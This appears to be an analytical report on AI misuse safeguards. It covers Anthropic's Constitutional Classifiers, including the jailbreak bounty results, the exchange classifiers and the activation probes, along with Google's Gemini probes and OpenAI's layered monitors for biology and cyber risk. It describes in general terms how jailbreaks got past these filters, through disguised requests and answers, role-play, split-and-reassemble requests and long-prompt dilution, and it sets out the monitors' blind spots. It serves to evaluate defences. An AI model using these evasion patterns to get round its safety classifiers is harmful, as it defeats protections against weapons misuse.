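The February 2025 challenge invited the public to try to get past a filter for chemical weapons content. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. The successful methods mostly disguised the request or the answer, or gave the model a role to play. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a complaint that the company was getting its security testing done for free, and Anthropic added cash prizes two days into the challenge.

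The figure of 339 participants is ambiguous. Anthropic's first account describes them as the people who tried to break the system, but its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes them as those who got past the first question. The figure may therefore leave out people who tried but never got past the first question.

According to the same report, each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their successful answers contained less detail than a helpful-only model's, which Anthropic offers as evidence that jailbreaks make the model less useful. Its table supports this on seven of the eight questions, but on the second the jailbroken answers scored higher (4.8 against 4.4).

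In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weakness. Still, members of the public found a universal jailbreak within a week, so the filter is best described as one that takes a lot of effort to break.

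Sharma and colleagues had tried to estimate how much partial protection is worth. Suppose that a weapon takes $N$ steps and that one failed step ends the project. A novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the best tester of the prototype, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of the full answer and a 40% chance of the weaker one, which makes the chance of completing a step $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. For 50 steps, the filter then changes the chance of success by a factor of

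$$\left(\frac{0.77}{0.95}\right)^{50} \approx \frac{1}{36{,}000}$$

The paper's own simulation gives a median reduction of 100,000-fold. Both numbers depend almost entirely on the assumption that one failed step ends the attempt. If the novice can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, the chance of completing a step is 94.7% with the filter and 99.75% without it. The reduction over 50 steps is then only about 13-fold. The researchers call their model illustrative and note that real novices could recover from some errors by asking further questions.

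### Activating ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, with the classifiers as the central control on misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this a precaution, because the company had not determined that the model needed the standard but could no longer rule out that it did. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older ASL-2 standard, which relied on refusal training and general abuse detection.

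Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, required safeguards to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and listed seven criteria.

| Criterion | Anthropic's published answer |
|---|---|
| Map the threats and the routes to catastrophic misuse | Consulted biosecurity experts; keeps the details internal |
| Build several layers of defence | Refusal training and two classifiers, with monitoring behind them |
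| Show by red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously useful help | Earlier human tests, plus tests of the release version |
| Find and repair bypasses promptly | Retraining on machine-written variants of each reported jailbreak |
| Name in advance the evidence that risk is acceptable, and review it | Offline classifiers, a bug bounty, and vendors who watch public forums and black markets |
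| Set conditions for trusted users | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
| Meet the same criteria on partners' platforms | Same classifiers there; documentation not published |

(A separate part of the standard protects the model's weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without any classifier.)

The policy gives no number for "robust". In its safeguards report, Anthropic takes the word to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in them. Anthropic acknowledges that a stricter reading would require protection against every route, or complete success against the main ones. It replies that the policy's rules on repair and monitoring assume that defences will sometimes fail, and that the policy calls for proportionate measures. This is a good answer to a demand for perfection, but a weaker one to an objection based on the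 red-teaming criterion, because that criterion's phrase "highly unlikely" sets a much higher standard than "significant obstacles".

Anthropic comes closest to giving a figure later in the report, where it expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It finds this tolerable because it assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that most jailbreaks make the answers worse. It admits some uncertainty about the first assumption, since an attacker might get a full plan in a short time and carry it out without further help.

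The case for the classifiers therefore depends on repairing them quickly. In one experiment, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and retrained the classifier on variants of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying the new classifier could take days. Retraining also raised the false-positive rate on GPQA's biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so doing it often could gradually make the filter less useful to biologists.

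### What the classifiers covered

The production classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, while most of the published evidence about human attackers came from the chemical weapons challenge and the 2024 prototype. The production classifiers were also smaller and had a lower false-positive target. The report lists these differences and warns that the deployed system might be less robust than the earlier results imply.

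Anthropic did test the release version on biology. The filter blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised variants of 25 harmful questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system. On undisguised material, it blocked all the questions from an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of a public virology test and 64.6% of WMDP, the dataset O'Brien and colleagues used in their filtering study. The company did not expect to block all of the public tests, which exclude the most dangerous material.

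Anthropic also said in its announcement that the measures were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can easily look up. They covered only harms from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Later classifiers cover more harms, and those for Claude Fable 5 block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

Some organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic required an existing relationship with the customer and checked that the organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. It then lifted particular classifier actions, kept monitoring the account, and reserved the right to switch the filter back on. An attacker who stole such a customer's access key would get the same exemption, so Anthropic also had vendors look for leaked keys.

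### What critics found missing

*Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that FAR AI, a safety research organisation, found a simple universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 in a six-hour test, and that the well-known jailbreaker Pliny succeeded on the first day. Both worked on chemical weapons, which the new classifiers did not yet cover. Anthropic had already said in its announcement that biological weapons account for the vast majority of the risk and that it was considering a wider scope. The bypasses do not show that the biological filter failed, but a customer who heard only that Claude Opus 4 had protections against such weapons could easily have assumed that they covered chemical ones.

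Another complaint, made in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, was that such plans were voluntary, so Anthropic could revise its own. On May 14, 2025, shortly before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard. Among insiders, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones under a state's control from the threats it covered, but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic called the revision minor, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filter.

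The delay that the filter imposes may also be too short. Fifty hours of a skilled person's time is not much in a project that lasts months, and others can reuse a jailbreak once somebody has found it. Anthropic's best evidence against this worry is a small trial in which 24 people with scientific or technical training but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak built in. The jailbreak group's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the internet search group, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Technical faults also disrupted the jailbreak group's access, which may have hurt its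 results even though Anthropic gave it an extra day. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would damage the model as much.

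## Constitutional Classifiers++: judging whole exchanges at lower cost

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described a redesign of the company's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had kept attacking the first design, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and had found two kinds of attack that got past it. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers make sense only when read with the request, which the output classifier does not receive.

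Both tricks make the model less able. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its lead over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. The researchers worry about this gap because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model even less. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the request, so the figures do not show how much that kind of disguise reduces the model's ability.

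### Reading the answer beside the request

An exchange classifier evaluates a model's answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. While the model writes, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time taking into account the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The system stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it does not start again with every batch.

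A dangerous request split into pieces may look harmless in the prompt, but the model has to reassemble it, often in the answer. The reassembled text tends to resemble the coded messages that the classifier has already learned to block. An innocent word that stands in for a dangerous one is also easier to recognise next to the passage that introduces it.

To judge whole exchanges, the team used its existing input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on examples generated from a constitution, and needed no new training method. This took about 50% more compute, because the older design had used a smaller model to read the answers.

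Anthropic paid outside testers to attack both designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to at least six of them, with each answer scoring at least half as much as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. With counts this small, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time even if the two designs were equally vulnerable per query.

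The testers' estimates of their hours also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Testers found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions under the older design, after an average of 27 hours, but only one that did so under the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

### Paying for the expensive classifier less often

To reduce cost, the team built a cascade in which a small exchange classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

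The first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second. If $c$ is that relative cost and $e$ is the share of traffic escalated, then

$$\text{total cost} = c + e = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43, \qquad \text{first stage's share} = \frac{1/3}{0.43} \approx 77\%$$

in units of one run of the larger classifier. The cheap stage therefore accounts for most of the bill, because every exchange goes through it. Even if it escalated nothing, the total would fall by only 23%. Further savings had to come from a cheaper first stage.

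Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. The updated larger classifier and its more efficient software pipeline account for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The formula above predicts 2.3, but it ignores differences in length between exchanges, among other things, so it is better for showing which parts of the system account for the cost than for predicting the exact saving.

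Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. As far as these counts show, saving compute did not weaken the filter.

### A probe on the model's own activations

The cheaper first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed. At token $t$, engineers join the activations from all the model's layers into one long list $\psi_t$. Training finds a weight for each number, collected in $W$, and an offset $b$:

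$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, computing it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score, and one flag is enough to stop an answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

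$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

In live use, the system keeps a moving average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, so it stores one number instead of the last 16. Moderate smoothing worked best in the team's tests, and much longer windows made the probe worse.

The labels cause another difficulty, because each one describes a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose that two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns to weapons. An ordinary training penalty would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers gave each position a weight that depends on its current score:

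$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same penalty for wrong estimates as in the first Constitutional Classifiers, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A position with a smoothed score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The harmless opening hardly affects training, so the probe can give it a low score without penalty. In a harmless exchange, the most confident false alarm gets the most weight, which is the one that would have interrupted a user. This weighting worked better than the running-maximum method of the first Constitutional Classifiers.

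The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, which was better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as good as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

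Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than averaging two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used to report the result, which slightly inflates it, but a plain average did nearly as well.

The production system runs the probe on every exchange. When the score passes a cut-off, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and a combined score determines whether to block it:

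$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score stays below the cut-off, the classifier never sees the exchange.

Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, as a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system usually scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared over 99% of what it received. The combined score flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so about 500 exchanges in a million would be refused.

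The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055 in the units used above, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Anthropic reports. On the stored red-teaming data, the researchers had found a setting that used 100 times less compute than running the Haiku classifier on everything. At the live escalation rate, the system uses about 18 times less.

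Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the added computation at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model such as Sonnet 4.5, because checking an escalated exchange takes about the same computation whichever model wrote the answer.

### How much better is the new filter?

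| System | Protected model | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
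| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to explain. The evidence for greater robustness is much weaker than it looks from the column of rates. Even if the final system were exactly as vulnerable per query as the oldest one, chance alone would split the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two campaigns at least this favourably to the final system about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which includes the oldest system's rate of 0.0187.

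The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that good would occur by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. The counts therefore give some support to judging whole exchanges, but very little evidence about whether the final version is more robust than the two before it.

These calculations give every query equal weight, although some were more threatening than others. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the largest reward to $35,000. Better information probably made the testers more effective, which would count in the newer systems' favour. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so testers may have stopped reporting some attacks that would have qualified as high-risk.

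The protected models differed as well. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

Even the number of queries depends on which users are included. The team counted only those who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else. On the final system, these users made about 114 attempts per estimated hour of work, so many attempts were presumably small variations or the output of scripts. This makes the total hard to compare with the same number of careful attempts by other people.

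Anthropic's announcement says that no tester has yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system. This is true if "universal" means getting answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability arguably qualifies, since it yielded answers to at least six of the eight.

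A similar claim about the two-classifier cascade later needed qualification. An earlier version of the paper's abstract said that no attack on that system had produced answers to all eight questions comparable to an unguarded model's. A footnote in the final paper adds that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper reports no such result for the final system, but the earlier jailbreaks are a good reason not to treat a lack of successful attacks in a bounty programme as evidence that experts would fail.

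The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals in the 2025 sample, which was not statistically significant. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that figure is about 32%. The final system refuses more than the two systems that came just before it, though that might be acceptable given the eightfold saving.

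Anthropic's policy promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust" as the initial ones. The redesign probably meets that promise because it closes two known weaknesses, though the published counts do not establish this. Keeping the promise also requires running the classifiers, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026.

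### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design through a different approach. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, so the results don't show whether they can detect disguised answers. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a probe trained on one kind of text still works on another, and they tested this in more detail than Anthropic did.

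Long prompts were the hardest case for the older probes. The researchers trained mostly on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of it ordinary program code. A simple linear probe missed 99% of these attacks because it averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes only about 1/9,000 of the average. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but gives a very long harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm.

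Their selected probe works between these extremes. It first computes a weighted average inside each window of $w = 10$ tokens, and then takes the highest result:

$$s = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

The value $v_j$ measures how harmful token $j$ looks, and the learned weight $\alpha_j$ measures how relevant it is. The probe computes both from the activations with a small neural network, so it is no longer linear. The result combines ten such scores, one for each set of learned weights.

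| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New machine-written disguises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
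| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe with the highest moving average looked best on most kinds of attack, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe flagged 11% of them and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the detector.

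Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe's design gets most of that benefit from training on short examples. It helped much less with attacks that develop over several turns, perhaps because the training set contained only 41 of them.

Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average in live operation, but it reads every layer and was trained with a different penalty. Kramár and colleagues did not test such a probe, so their false-alarm rates may not apply to it. Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens when they analysed the probe, so their published comparisons don't measure how well it handles prompts 45 times as long.

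The Google researchers chose their cut-offs by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. They lowered this ratio from 50 to one after seeing how many attacks got through. With the change, the selected design's miss rate fell from 10% to 3% on the long attacks and from 70% to 42% on the new disguises.

Google's cascade relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Anthropic's probe can let an exchange through by itself, but a high score always leads to the second classifier. Google's design saves a little more, but the probe can block users without a second check. One version of Google's cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. Google's paper gives two different figures, about 8%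 and 3%, for the share of queries the probe passes to the language model at the setting with the fewest errors.

Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output far more easily than its internal representations. Google's selected probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks but missed twice as many of the new disguises. Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifiers used stored attacks, written before the attackers had a probe to defeat. Its testers attacked the final system live, but the probe and classifier were working together, so the results cannot show which was harder to fool.

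Activations can also shift without an attacker. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that an ordinary typing error causes a large change at the misspelt token, although the model mostly still understands what the user wants. The change fades quickly over the following tokens, and a probe that reads from a point after the user's message is less affected. Anthropic's averaging over neighbouring tokens might help for a similar reason, but nobody seems to have tested this.

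How well probes work on data that differs from their training data varies by task. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often probes scored a positive example higher than a negative one, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary probes trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 63% on another, and in one test of harmful-content detection, they averaged 78% on related data. Expressing the activations relative to a fixed set of reference examples raised the mathematics result to 75% but did not help with harmful content.

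The most encouraging evidence comes from a different problem, detecting when an AI agent has read instructions that an attacker planted in a document or web page. On the same measure, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that probes scored 96% to 100% against attacks designed to evade detection, without being retrained. Larger training sets also narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Planted instructions may be easier to recognise than a dual-use question from a user, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a weapons filter would work.

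Anthropic has kept using filters of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers among the model's protections against chemical and biological misuse, and the security vendor NeuralTrust says the model's cybersecurity filter is also a probe followed by a trained classifier. However, an old probe's cut-off can stop working properly on a new model, the problem named in the title of *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). The red-teaming results for Sonnet 4.5 therefore apply only loosely to later models.

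## OpenAI's layered safeguards for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI also screens conversations with a cascade, but its second stage is a reasoning model that compares each answer with a written policy. In July 2025 the company applied this monitor to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by itself. ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology under its Preparedness Framework.

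OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for High capability. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because earlier models were already close to that threshold and several small gains could together push a model past it. In August, OpenAI made the same choice for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5.

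### The two-tier monitor

The first tier is a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation touches on biology, so it does not have to distinguish a vaccine question from a weapons question. Only conversations that touch on biology reach the second tier, a reasoning model that classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk class. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the current version of this second model to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that takes a written policy as part of its input. Staff can in principle amend a rule in such a system without generating new training examples.

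Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, and a false positive in the first tier uses some computing time but does not cause a refusal. As in any cascade, a false negative is more serious, and one can occur when a biology question is disguised.

In OpenAI's tests for ChatGPT agent, the monitor had a recall of 84%, so it missed about one in six of the examples it should have caught. The model's training prevented bad answers to 88% of the prompts in one set and 97% in another. Because the three figures come from different test sets, they can't be multiplied to get a failure rate for the two layers together. OpenAI also planned to patch weaknesses quickly and ban users who broke the rules.

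Outside experts measured what an attacker would gain if these layers failed. Staff at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals, and it answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the literature. OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts gave the agent an average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, but OpenAI reports that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Those mistakes support OpenAI's case, because someone who keeps asking for corrections must get past the monitor repeatedly.

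### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, the company developed cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released that month, and extended them to the general-purpose GPT-5.4 in March.

GPT-5.6 added classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's and Google's probes do. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses its output while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes. A false alarm therefore causes a short pause if the second check correctly clears the answer. NeuralTrust saw a change of strategy in the GPT-5.6 safeguards. In its view, severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so OpenAI now puts barriers along the whole chain and treats refusal training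 as only one of them.

Those barriers became more important with OpenAI's next model, Astra. On August 7, 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later.

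The evidence for the designation is fairly strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, although OpenAI suspects the model memorized some of the flaws during training. On a set of flaws disclosed after its training data ended, its success rate was 31.5%, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. In a supervised laboratory run, it broke out of a hardened browser after 29 hours. That copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

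Irregular, a security firm, also measured a large increase. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference from OpenAI's results may come from resources, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access.

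### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI put much of its new work into getting the model itself to refuse harmful requests. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The full results cover five kinds of attack and include two smaller models released later in September.

| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
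|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI rated Astra Critical only in cybersecurity, which is also the field where Astra refused the smallest share of attacks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%).

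These tests cover the model without the monitors used in production, so they understate the protection a real attacker would face. But other features make the result look better than it is. Attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which lowers those models' scores and exaggerates the improvement. Half of the prompts also came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, but the company reports only the combined result. If Astra refused every prompt in the other half, it refused 83% of those from the unfamiliar attacker.

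The figure also counts each attack once, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. For this reason, OpenAI ran a second test in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a set budget. OpenAI reports that Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

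The new training apparently made Astra much harder to trick without making it safer everywhere. On difficult cyber conversations drawn from real use, its average safety score was 0.970 out of 1, slightly below the 0.983 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better than Sol in the more realistic of two sets of agent tasks, scoring 0.997 against 0.985.

### How much a second layer adds

For Astra, the first tier of the monitor uses both activation classifiers and an updated version of the older topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoning model. This design favours recall. The monitor covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and it blocks some dual-use help that the model itself would give, such as troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or, for users without trusted access, running large-scale automated searches for software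 flaws.

Suppose that this classifier system misses 5% of the attacks in the cyber jailbreak set. (The 5% is an assumption, not a measurement.) Write $a$ for the share of attacks that get past the model, and $q$ for the share of *those* attacks that the classifier system also misses. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = a\,q = 0.085 \times 0.05 \approx 0.4\%$$

if the two layers make independent errors. If instead every attack that the classifiers miss is also one that defeats the model, $q$ rises to $0.05/0.085$, or about 59%, and

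$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.085 \times \frac{0.05}{0.085} = 5\%$$

In that case the model's refusals add no protection beyond the classifiers. An attacker making independent attempts would need about 163 of them for an even chance of success at the lower failure rate, but only 14 at the higher one. Each layer has the same individual error rate in both cases, so testing the layers separately cannot show which case applies.

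To address this problem, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers and offline tools "to decorrelate our safeguards". That should help, but both layers still enforce policies written by the same company, and an attacker who has beaten one can concentrate on the other. The most useful number would be $q$, which testers could measure by running the complete system against only the attacks that beat the model.

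OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together, but describes the results mostly without numbers. Neither known jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced working attacks on ExploitBench. But searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got help with developing attacks, and OpenAI then added defences against them. One measured part of this automated work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack.

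### Risky accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with two refusal boundaries for cybersecurity. The model gives a good deal of dual-use help under the standard boundary, but refuses most of it under a stricter one that OpenAI applies to accounts it considers higher risk. Two people could therefore ask Astra the same question about a software flaw and get different answers because of what they had asked before. There is a similar boundary for biology.

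The monitors also examine more context for these accounts, because a user can spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI does not say how far back this monitoring goes or what makes an account risky, though publishing those rules would help people stay just within them.

An account that exceeds a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw the most advanced biology or cyber features, or suspend or ban the account. Many people reach the model through another company's app. OpenAI can act against one of these users without cutting off the whole app, but only if the company attaches an identifier to each user's traffic.

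Account-level enforcement works best against someone who needs many attempts. In the example above, a person who tries 163 times will usually leave a long record of blocked requests, but a person who needs only 14 attempts may finish before anyone reviews the account. Attackers can also open new accounts or steal trusted ones, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where the same work can be used for attack or defence.

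### Daybreak and the cost to defenders

Security researchers often have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, but they mostly cannot do this with Astra under its standard safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of legitimate defensive work, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept attack and 7.4% of authorised attack exercises. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the general release as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review.

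Daybreak is OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, and its Daybreak Blue access loosens the safeguards for defenders. With Daybreak Blue, Astra's completion rates rose to 92% for proof-of-concept attacks and 76.9% for attack exercises, and it completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. Even with this access, limits remain on a broader set of advanced cyber requests, of which Astra completed only 3.5%.

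The gap between 2.4% and 92% is a fair measure of how much the standard safeguards hinder a defender who has not been admitted, and of how much depends on the vetting. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals verify their identity, and individual members must turn on extra account security to get the looser settings. OpenAI planned to start advanced cyber work with a small group of testers and expand access later. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

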